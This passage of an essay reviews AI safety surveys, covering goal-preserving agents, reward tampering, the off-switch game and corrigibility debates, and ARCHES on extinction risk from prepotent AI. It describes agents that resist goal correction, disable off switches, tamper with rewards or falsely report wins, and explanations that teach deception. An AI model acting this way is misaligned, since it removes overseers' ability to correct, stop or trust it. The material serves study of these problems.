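The other three problems arise because the usual theory describes an agent as a single thing, separate from its surroundings and able to reason without limit. But a robot is part of the world it acts on, and an AI system may run as many copies at once, so it is unclear what counts as one agent. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning also runs into paradoxes related to Gödel's theorems, a problem that the conference version leaves out. The review justifies listing such esoteric problems by citing Yudkowsky's "security mindset", the view that designers should guard against everything not guaranteed to go right. That standard is demanding, and a traditional AI researcher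 might reasonably ask whether any engineering project has met it.

### Agents that protect their goals

The review gives most papers only a sentence or two, and the papers themselves translate the informal ideas into academic terms. One example is the claim that an intelligent agent will protect its own goals, which Steve Omohundro had argued for informally in 2008. A chess program that turned into a poetry program would win fewer games of chess, so the change is bad when judged by the program's current goal.

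Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only some agents. In their model, a utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent acts on the world and chooses its next utility function, which may be the one it already has. Later scores are discounted by a constant factor per step.

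Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady utility of *u* adds up to *u* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*u*. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.5 per step, and that an agent that no longer cared about chess would earn 0.1 by the original measure. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future.

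| Agent | How it values the future | Goal left alone | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its play would not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for the change in its play | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that changes its goal, which gives it a perfect score. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep that score, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal unchanged.

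The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every later version of it will also act optimally by that function. In the proof, the agent considers becoming a version that would act worse after some observation. Since the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the switch lowers its expected utility by its present measure, so an optimal agent will not make it. The same argument then applies at the next step. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy leaves the goal unchanged. Knowing that all optimal policies do so is more useful for safety, because a designer cannot choose which one the agent will find.

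Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that part of this is "nearly tautological", since an agent that judges everything by its original goal will naturally do well by that goal. The conditions are more informative, and the 2018 review restates them as three assumptions and gives cases in which each one fails:

1. The agent must have a model of the world and judge possible futures by its current utility function. Model-free reinforcement learning violates this. A model-free agent learns from the rewards it actually receives, so if tampering with its reward function brings higher rewards, it can learn to tamper.
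2. The agent must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its later behaviour. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning violate this. Q-learning values an action at the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, as if the agent were sure to go on choosing the best action.
3. The reward function must not itself favour self-modification. This may fail when the system learns its reward function, because nobody has checked everything that the learned function rewards.

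Standard Q-learning is also model-free, so it violates the first two assumptions. DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, one of the best-known successes of the time, used a form of Q-learning. The theorem therefore did not apply to some of the systems a machine learning researcher in 2018 was most likely to have built, though the review at least made it easy to see why.

The theorem doesn't cover another way of cheating. The realistic chess agent won't change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. A more serious drawback is that a realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it, so it will resist their attempts to correct it.

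### The off-switch game

Nate Soares and colleagues, mostly at MIRI, had named this problem corrigibility in a 2015 workshop paper. They looked for a change to an agent's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise affecting its behaviour. The best they could do was make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restated the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

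Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the human stops it in exactly the cases where the action would be harmful. It needs no special rule about off switches, since it treats being switched off as evidence that the action was a bad idea. If it instead expected lightning to trigger the switch half the time, deferring would be worth −1 and it would do better to switch itself off.

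This was a good translation for an academic audience, since it reduces to a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also connect it to the economics of employers and employees, where a company has to give a worker reasons to act in its interest. But the result depends on the robot being unsure and the human being competent. The next table varies both, and adds a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. (The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake.)

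| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to an informed human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Deferring to an informed human is never worse than acting, but when the human is fallible, a robot that is 99% sure does better to act at once, which in this game means bypassing the off switch. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A designer could make the robot less sure of itself, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their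 game. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### Carey and Milli on obedience

The review has one sentence on the debate over whether a robot should ever ignore a shutdown command, which says that some call this a feature and others a bug. The full arguments are more interesting and somewhat less opposed than that summary suggests.

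Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. If that person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot can do better by working out what they want from the whole history of orders and sometimes disobeying. They prove that, for a robot with a correct model of the person, blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. As such a robot learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are best.

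But they also examined what happens when the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more. They therefore recommend giving a robot a richer model than it seems to need, so that it errs towards obedience. To detect a missing consideration, they suggest checking whether the robot would obey its first order. With one simple method of inferring preferences, it almost always should, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something.

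*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, argues that there is a flaw in the off-switch game, which is based on the general framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things and that its programmers made no mistakes, but an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong.

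In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows *θ*, and the robot must infer it from the human's orders. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of its orders, and telling it more about *θ* doesn't help. *θ* is 1 in half of these cases, so the error leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human expects a loss whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

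A hard-coded switch helps. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a way to avoid the switch, the loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward meant to make it exactly indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts. Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works.

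Both sides agree that a wrong model makes disobedience dangerous, but they disagree about whether a robot will reliably notice that its model is wrong. Carey seems right that a system which handles some kinds of error will remain incorrigible with respect to the others. If designers could list every possible error in advance, they would have much less need for an off switch. Still, Carey's results show that a hard-coded switch isn't a solution either.

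Researchers have kept using the example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends it to arbitrary beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the original paper did not fully develop the problem within formal game theory, and shows that in its version the human has no reason to lie to the robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for robots that may refuse orders, and cites Milli and colleagues' paper.

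*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that a robot may remain unsure of a person's goal even after watching them act perfectly rationally. Suppose someone who wants tea has to start by filling the kettle, while someone who wants coffee is equally likely to start by filling the kettle or grinding the beans. A robot that starts with no idea which drink the person wants, and sees them fill the kettle, can only raise its probability for tea from one half to two thirds. Some doubt is useful in the off-switch game, but a robot that has to help make the drink needs to know which one the person wants.

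### The authors' own field

The review's choice of material reflects its writers' backgrounds. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hutter and Shane Legg's definition of intelligence, by which AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Their section on formal models of AGI consists mostly of extensions to AIXI, and they call reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building AGI. Everitt or Hutter co-wrote 13 of the works they cite, including the DeepMind agenda and the five-statistics paper.

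The review covers some topics that specialists in another field might well have left out, such as malign belief distributions, which are a problem for the universal distribution that AIXI is based on. It also mostly assumes that an AGI will be an agent with a goal. It reports Eric Drexler's alternative, in which specialized AI tools do more and more of AI research and collectively become superhuman without any of them being an agent. It then spends a paragraph on reasons to doubt that people would stop at tools.

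This background also had advantages. The 2016 theorem and the five-statistics paper both grew out of MIRIx workshops, which MIRI supported, so Everitt and Hutter knew the alignment community's problems firsthand and could express them in the notation of academic reinforcement learning. Their confidence in reinforcement learning has also held up fairly well. Learning a reward function from people's comparisons, which the review covers in one paragraph, later became a standard way to train language models. AIXI was probably less useful to traditional AI researchers who wanted to know how to change their own work. The selection was not narrow, since the longer version covers Stoic ethics, encrypted neural networks and the emotional circuitry that humans share with other mammals.

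One participant in an online discussion about how software engineers could move into safety research called the review OK and said that it covered a lot of ground, but did not find its organization satisfying. The review was a couple of years old by then, and the participant had seen no other literature review of the field.

The participant gave no reasons, but some are easy to find. Value specification is broad enough to include video-clip comparisons, Goodhart's law and brain emulation. The section on solutions includes none for subagents or malign belief distributions. Separate headings also hide a conflict between the clusters on reliability, which requires an agent to keep its goals, and corrigibility, which requires it to let people change them. Under reliability, the review says that Q-learning does not anticipate changes to itself, which violates an assumption the agent needs to protect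 its goals. A page later, under corrigibility, it presents the same property as a way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. The review does not connect the two passages, and a newcomer who read only one would learn only half of the problem.

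## ARCHES (2020): existing research areas judged by their bearing on human extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch, of CHAI in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the University of Montreal, start by asking how AI could cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* started from ways in which machine learning systems go wrong, and the 2018 review started from nine research agendas. Critch and Krueger go on to consider how each of 29 research directions, many of which people would pursue anyway for other reasons, might make extinction more or less likely.

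Critch and Krueger write for AI researchers who already have some interest in the subject, and they don't try to show that extinction is likely. They argue that if it happens within a century, people will probably have caused it. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries of natural hazards. Laplace's law of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the risk of natural extinction in the next century at 1 in 102, or about 1%. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies. Critch and Krueger focus on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because it is more concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

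Critch and Krueger also suggest two reasons why researchers had written so little about human extinction in technical papers. Some academics were put off by the association with science fiction. Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it with smaller examples. Critch and Krueger cite *Concrete Problems* for the second reason.

### Prepotent AI

ARCHES calls an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity already has, including through farming and industry, and nobody could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try. The first condition roughly matches Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI".

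Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough. A system might outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined. It might copy itself and use up resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. A virus can similarly kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system. Or the system might persuade nations to give up control of their resources.

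The virus shows why Critch and Krueger did not start from superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A system could be very dangerous without most of those abilities. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seem to assume something like a rational agent, and Critch and Krueger wanted to include systems that nobody would call agents. One of their examples is an economy of automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers.

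On his web page for the report, Critch describes prepotence as "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". This is right about superintelligence if Bostrom's argument holds, but less clearly right about human-level AI, since a single machine as clever as a person might be easy to unplug.

Prepotence is also hard to test for, because it depends on the rest of the world as well as on the system. In one of the report's scenarios, a system stays the same, but a war weakens humanity so much that people can no longer survive the system's effects. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous theory of how to recognize prepotence in advance, but they don't have one.

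ARCHES argues that prepotent AI would be dangerous because humans are fragile. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large and unstoppable changes to the Earth would therefore kill everyone unless somebody took care to prevent it, just as most planets picked at random would be uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that developers would not pick a system at random, but say that how much care would be enough is beyond the scope of their report.

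ARCHES sorts the routes to disaster by what the developers knew and intended. There may be no single team responsible, as when one company's system gains an ability it lacked from an algorithm that another company published. A team may fail to notice that its system is prepotent, or that people could not survive it. It may lose control of a system it knows to be dangerous, or it may deploy one deliberately. Four social conditions make these events more likely: races between developers, the economic displacement of people, their mental or physical decline as machines do more for them, and poor discussion of the risks.

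### One person or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation. They prefer this word to "alignment" because it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with several people who disagree. They write "single/single" for one person delegating to one system, "single/multi" for one person delegating to several systems, and so on, giving the number of people first. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one.

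Delegating well takes three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. A chief executive needs all three when delegating to an employee, where control includes being able to cancel the employee's building pass.

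| People and systems | Number of directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 12 | Transparency (comprehension), preference learning (instruction), corrigibility (control) |
| Single/multi | 8 | Making messages between machines readable (comprehension), human oversight at each level of a hierarchy of systems (instruction) |
| Multi/single | 5 | Resolving disagreements over plans (instruction), shareable control of a system's execution (control) |
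| Multi/multi | 4 | Criteria for overseeing what systems are capable of (comprehension), human-compatible equilibria (control) |

ARCHES uses the scheme to draw attention to the last row. Once one person can safely delegate to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers will want to sell copies. The world could then fill with systems that each serve their owner well but whose combined effects nobody has studied. Progress on single/single delegation could therefore do harm by encouraging companies to release systems too early.

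History has examples on both sides. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But trading algorithms owned by competing firms contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing for the worse pattern, because pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear. They don't predict which pattern AI will follow.

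It is a little surprising, then, that 20 of the 29 directions in ARCHES involve only one human stakeholder. Its justification is that discoveries about simpler cases should carry over to harder ones, and there was also much more existing work on the simpler cases to describe.

### Transparency and preference learning

The report discusses each research direction under recurring headings, which cover an analogy from human society, a scenario in which the research might prevent extinction, its uses in other research directions, existing work and possible side effects. Some entries leave out a heading.

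Transparency, the first direction, means being able to inspect the inner workings of an AI system. ARCHES compares this to requiring companies to keep records for the tax authorities, which makes it harder for them to spend money on crime. People need something similar for AI because they can't understand a machine by imagining themselves in its place. Critch and Krueger describe an image classifier that was right 86% of the time, but researchers could fool it on 68% of images by changing one of their 1,024 pixels. Another classifier mistook a specially made toy turtle for a rifle from almost every angle.

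Existing work included tools for visualizing what happens inside a neural network and methods for finding the few input features that most affect a decision. Some systems also explained their decisions in ordinary language, but the explanations did not always match how they had reached those decisions. The entry describes two possible harms. The more worrying one is that training a system to give convincing explanations also teaches it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. The other is that transparency tools might help engineers build much more complex systems but fail on the most dangerous ones. Later directions on messages between machines and on reports passed up a hierarchy of AI systems would use the same transparency methods.

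Preference learning, the sixth direction, is about getting a system to learn what people want and act on it. A chief executive who asks an employee to help raise profits also hopes the employee won't hack a competitor's bank account or plot to replace her. She can't list everything she doesn't want, so the employee has to infer it. The paperclip-making AI needs similar judgement, but it can't be so cautious that it makes no paperclips, because its owners will then replace it with a system that does make them.

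The links to other directions are especially useful here, because they show why the problem is difficult. Critch and Krueger write a person's behaviour as

*b* = *B*(*p*)

where *p* stands for the person's preferences and *B* for everything that turns preferences into behaviour, including beliefs, memory and attention. A system observes *b* and has to work backwards to *p*, which it can't do without knowing something about *B*. Suppose a law student fails an exam. If the student reads slowly and has a poor memory, the exam was probably too hard. If the student reads fast and remembers everything, a lack of interest is more likely. The directions on bounded rationality, human beliefs and human cognition would all help to fill in *B*.

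Existing work ranged from product recommendations to the cooperative framework behind the off-switch game. In one set of experiments, robots that took people's actions literally were more robust than robots that assumed people were trying to teach them something, even when people were trying to teach. In this entry, ARCHES suggests that two of the five concrete problems, side effects and reward hacking, could be sources of temporary rules of thumb until somebody finds a more general solution. The main potential harm is that a system that knows exactly what people want could satisfy their short-term wishes to win their trust, and then exploit it.

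Under corrigibility, ARCHES cites the off-switch game and the replies by Carey and by Milli and colleagues, and identifies few side effects beyond the danger of trusting a solution too much. These entries show how a field might matter, but not how likely the benefits or harms are. Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary" and deliberately avoid ranking the directions, though a student choosing a thesis topic would still want to know which ones to prefer.

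### Critch's scores for established fields

Five months later, Critch published his own ranking of ten established fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), on the Alignment Forum. He gave each field three scores out of 10, for how much new research in it would reduce existential risk, how much a researcher worried about that risk would learn from it, and how neglected it was. The first score allows for harmful uses of the research. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had taken almost no account of other researchers' views.

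| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The scores mostly follow from one idea about how technical research can help. Critch expects the public and governments to make growing demands of AI companies, for example that their systems be fair or not cause extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away than if researchers have already published them. Critch therefore thinks computer scientists should anticipate reasonable demands and show that companies could meet them.

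Critch rates preference learning poorly because companies will pay for it anyway, to sell products and advertisements. He extends this criticism to alignment research in general, arguing that it makes powerful systems usable sooner and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He was nervous about posting this on the Alignment Forum. His forecast that the field would not stay neglected has held up well, as the training of language models shows.

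Agent foundations has the highest educational score of all ten fields because its researchers question the assumptions behind everyone else's work. In Critch's example, people delegate a million tasks to AI systems, and each task carries the same small, independent risk of causing extinction. For even a 55% chance of surviving them all, the risk per task can be no more than about 6 in 10 million. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per task would leave only about 1 chance in 22,000 of survival. The helpfulness score is low because a better understanding of decisions would also help advertisers manipulate people, or help someone build a powerful system with bad goals. Critch estimated that MIRI was responsible for about half of the world's progress in this field.

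Fairness research already answers a public demand, and it makes engineers think about values that serve a whole society. Critch adds that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He bases his case for computational social choice on a longer-term forecast. He expects companies to sell alignable AI widely instead of keeping it to themselves. After that, he expects events to move too fast for people to follow, and algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to let future AI systems design that governance, because people would have no independent way to check the systems' answers.

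On accountability, Critch compares AI companies with drug companies. A drug company must be certified before it can make synthetic viruses, and it must follow standard safety rules and undergo outside audits. In 2020, nothing similar applied to a technology company experimenting with dangerous AI in its own laboratory. Critch hoped researchers who worked on unaccountable products would begin to worry about unaccountable companies too. Accountability scores only 3 for educational value because there was very little technical work to learn from.

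### Objections in the comments

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, thought Critch had skipped the standard argument for alignment, which is that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. Christiano also doubted that better methods merely speed up deployment. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release a more reliable product, scoring 7 and 3 instead of 5 and 5. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than anything else that companies in effect wait for a fixed level of it, and research just helps them reach it sooner. Neither offered data on how companies decide when to release a product.

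A commenter called Nisan used Critch's own reasoning to question his low score for alignment, suggesting that better alignment methods might support the demand that companies not sell products that do things "literally no one wants". Rohin Shah made a similar point about preference learning. He argued that the public will mostly demand vaguely worded properties, such as fairness, and that engineers will need a way to train systems to have them. This argument fits Critch's theory so well that his score of 1 for preference learning seems too low. His score of 8 for interpretability adds to the doubt, because he expects companies to pursue it to speed up product development, which is his main complaint about preference learning. He scores interpretability higher because interpretable systems would make it easier for rival institutions and countries to check on each other and reach agreements.

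Other commenters questioned fields that Critch had scored highly. Daniel Filan objected that Critch wrote as if demands for accountability were usually good, although regulation often protects established companies from competitors. Critch disagreed with the analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators in that industry already require a paper trail of every step in development, audit it, and can keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without any new research on accountability, fairness or interpretability. This is a serious problem for Critch's argument, at least where people demand oversight of a company rather than some property of its systems.

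Vanessa Kosoy thought the right priorities depended on facts Critch had not established, such as whether aligning AI with society would become easy once somebody had aligned one system with one user. Critch answered by pointing to a follow-up post about society-wide failures, which he saw as most of the extinction risk from advanced AI. He argued the point more fully in a reply to Christiano, who had suggested that AI systems that represent people's interests well could help them understand and influence society. Critch said that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier and may bring disaster closer.

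### Exclusions, vocabulary and length

Critch and Krueger say what ARCHES leaves out. It doesn't discuss catastrophes short of extinction, futures in which humanity survives but stagnates, the benefits of AI, or what it would mean for AI to benefit everyone. It doesn't settle whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained, and it mostly sets aside cases in which people could prevent their extinction at every stage but never do. It also omits weapons that people might develop with AI's help, which is the strangest omission because the introduction lists bioterrorism among the ways humanity could die out. Critch and Krueger apologize for falling "woefully short" of a fair overview of the existing work on each direction.

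Because of its focus on extinction, ARCHES calls a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive it, so an unstoppable system that kept everyone alive in misery would not count. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that others may want a different threshold, but a reader who knows the usual meaning of the word could easily be misled.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises the clarity of the new terms "existential safety", "delegation" and "prepotent AI", which its writer had come across in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. In his own post, Critch argued for keeping three terms apart. "AI safety" includes the safety of self-driving cars, "alignment" means getting a system to do what some person or institution wants, and "existential safety"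 means avoiding risks as serious as extinction. He traced "alignment" to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, and said that none of the later alignment literature on existential risk had cited it. He made little use of "prepotent" in the post and mostly wrote about "transformative" AI. Christiano strongly agreed that separate terms were useful, but thought that "AI existential safety forum" was a bit of a mouthful.

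The report runs to more than 100 pages before its reference list, so many readers relied on summaries. One of the first commenters in the forum thread *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* wrote "Wow, this is long" and asked for key quotes or a summary. A reader later wrote one, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The Alignment Newsletter's summary covered only the introduction and the categories, because the 29 research directions would have taken too much space.

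## What the three surveys cite and what they leave out

The three surveys list 652 references between them. The references show which literatures the surveys' authors wanted to connect, and a newcomer who follows them will find some fields and miss others.

### A count of the references

The table counts each entry once, by its subject and its listed place of publication. Technical papers on AI safety count as AI research even if they appeared only as preprints or at workshops. Posts on an institute's blog count as blog posts. Some entries could go under either AI or another academic field, so the first two rows may be off by several entries.

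| Kind of reference | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Everitt and colleagues (2018) | ARCHES (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 123 (72%) | 103 (49%) | 119 (44%) |
| Other academic fields | 36 (21%) | 42 (20%) | 126 (46%) |
| Institute reports | 2 (1%) | 11 (5%) | 8 (3%) |
| Forum and blog posts by alignment writers | 3 (2%) | 12 (6%) | 4 (1%) |
| Policy documents, news, company pages and other items | 6 (4%) | 42 (20%) | 15 (6%) |
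| Total | 170 | 210 | 272 |

The 2016 reference list looks much like one from any long machine learning paper. The 2018 list has the most forum and blog posts, but also a lot of policy material, such as news stories about AI investment in South Korea and Japan. ARCHES cites slightly more work from other academic fields than from AI. Its sources include studies of groupthink, climate politics and the effect of screens on children's sleep.

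All three surveys cite very little forum literature. Only 19 of the 652 entries are posts by alignment writers, and only three of those are on LessWrong. The 2016 list includes Armstrong's post on reduced impact, and the 2018 list includes Yudkowsky's "Value is fragile" and "Hard takeoff". ARCHES cites no LessWrong posts but cites two from more technical alignment forums.

The surveys draw on informal writing more than these numbers show. Amodei and colleagues say that two of the three posts they cite, both by members of their own team, inspired parts of the paper. Their paragraph on the "futurist community" cites 11 works, all books, papers or reports. Everitt and colleagues relied on posts most heavily for ideas that had no academic version yet. One is the approval-directed agent, which picks the actions its overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Their account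 of it relies entirely on two posts by Paul Christiano and one by Ajeya Cotra. The posts also explain how a chain of such agents might help the person at the top judge more accurately.

Nine works appear in all three reference lists. Two are on superintelligence (Bostrom's book and a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky), two are on inputs that fool neural networks, and three are on inferring what people want, including the off-switch game paper. The other two are the research priorities by Russell and colleagues and a MIRI researcher's proposal for limiting how hard a system optimizes. None is a forum post, and none comes from economics, philosophical decision theory or research on fairness.

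The bridging surveys also cite each other inconsistently. The 2016 paper does not cite Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier survey. The 2018 review cites both. Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five research agendas, including *Concrete Problems*, but never cite the 2018 review, perhaps because it was not an agenda itself. A newcomer who started with ARCHES would not have learned of the review, though it was the closest thing to an overview of the field.

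A citation is also weak evidence that anyone read the work. Amodei and colleagues cite three sources for the generalized method of moments, a statistical technique from econometrics. Two are by Lars Peter Hansen, who developed it. The third, a chapter called "Networks and economic life" in a handbook of economic sociology, is almost certainly a mistake. The same reference list includes one paper on advertising systems twice, and the 2018 review's list includes the review itself. These errors hardly matter, but someone simply counting citations would count the handbook chapter as a link between machine learning and sociology.

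### Coverage by topic

The next table compares the surveys on nine topics that matter to alignment researchers or to neighbouring fields.

| Topic | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Everitt and colleagues (2018) | ARCHES (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | One of the five main problems | Discussed at length | Brief, under preference learning |
| Corrigibility | A parenthesis, under another name | A subsection with four approaches | One of the 29 research directions |
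| Decision theory | One MIRI paper, cited in passing | Four sentences and two papers | Mostly through game theory |
| Logical uncertainty | Two MIRI papers, cited in passing | Two short passages | MIRI papers in the reference list |
| Goodhart's law | One of six causes of reward hacking | Part of a paragraph on economics | One paper in the reference list |
| Principal-agent theory | The idea in a footnote, without the name | One sentence and one paper | Delegation throughout, but few economic sources |
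| Multi-agent problems | One approach to side effects | On the list of neglected problems | 17 of the 29 directions involve several people or systems |
| Safety engineering | Control theory and aircraft software | Verification and containment | About 20 works on accidents and reliable organizations |
| Fairness | One question and six references | One company blog post | Part of the introduction, three papers and a workshop |

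None of the three surveys covers every topic well, and each is strongest where another is weak. Someone who read all three would get a fair introduction to most of these topics, but few people outside the field were likely to do so.

A survey's definition of safety strongly affects which safety engineering research it cites. The 2016 and 2018 surveys treat safety as a property of a machine, so they cite work on proving that software behaves correctly, keeping a system within safe limits, or confining it. ARCHES also cites research on the organizations that run dangerous machines. One source is Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to others. ARCHES also cites Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, who studied organizations such as naval flight crews and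 nuclear plants that operate with surprisingly few accidents. Perrow and these researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents, which matters to anyone designing an AI company's safety procedures. Raji and Dobbe's critique of the 2016 paper was largely that it lacked this kind of knowledge. None of the three surveys cites Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known researcher on the safety of software-controlled systems.

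ARCHES also cites six American patents and patent applications on tasks such as shutting down a computer in a cluster or upgrading network equipment while it is running, probably for a research direction on shutdown and handoff. This was a sensible place to look, since engineers who run large networks have for decades had to switch off parts of them safely. Neither of the other surveys mentions this work.

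The surveys differ most in how they treat multi-agent problems. Amodei and colleagues consider other agents mainly because a robot's side effects may harm them. Critch and Krueger ask whether people would keep a place in an economy full of machines. In their example, a business owner, Alice, starts a blog to attract clients. To keep up in Google's rankings, she hires a firm to choose the layout, then to choose the headlines, and finally to write the posts, leaving her no role in it. They want to find roles in which nobody has a reason to replace a person with a machine. They begin with the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of a "program equilibrium". Each of two players submits a program to play on their behalf, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's.

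ARCHES approaches decision theory the same way. Two programs that can read each other's code might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but if each one simulates the other, the simulations never end. Critch had shown in a logic journal that programs can avoid this by looking for a proof that the other will cooperate. That result came out of agent foundations, but ARCHES presents it as a contribution to game theory, where a mathematically trained reader would know what to read next. The 2018 review took a different approach, which was more likely to confuse its readers.

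### Decision theory without the philosophers

Everitt and colleagues give decision theory one paragraph. They call causal and evidential decision theory the two most established theories for agents that are part of their environment, and cite a paper by Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter that formalizes both for a series of decisions. They add that both theories seem to recommend the "wrong" choice in some situations. They say functional decision theory "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of both, and cite a 2017 preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares.

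Newcomb's problem illustrates the supposed weakness of causal decision theory. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers someone two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to leave the clear box behind, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box and compares the expected winnings:

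- Taking only the closed box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

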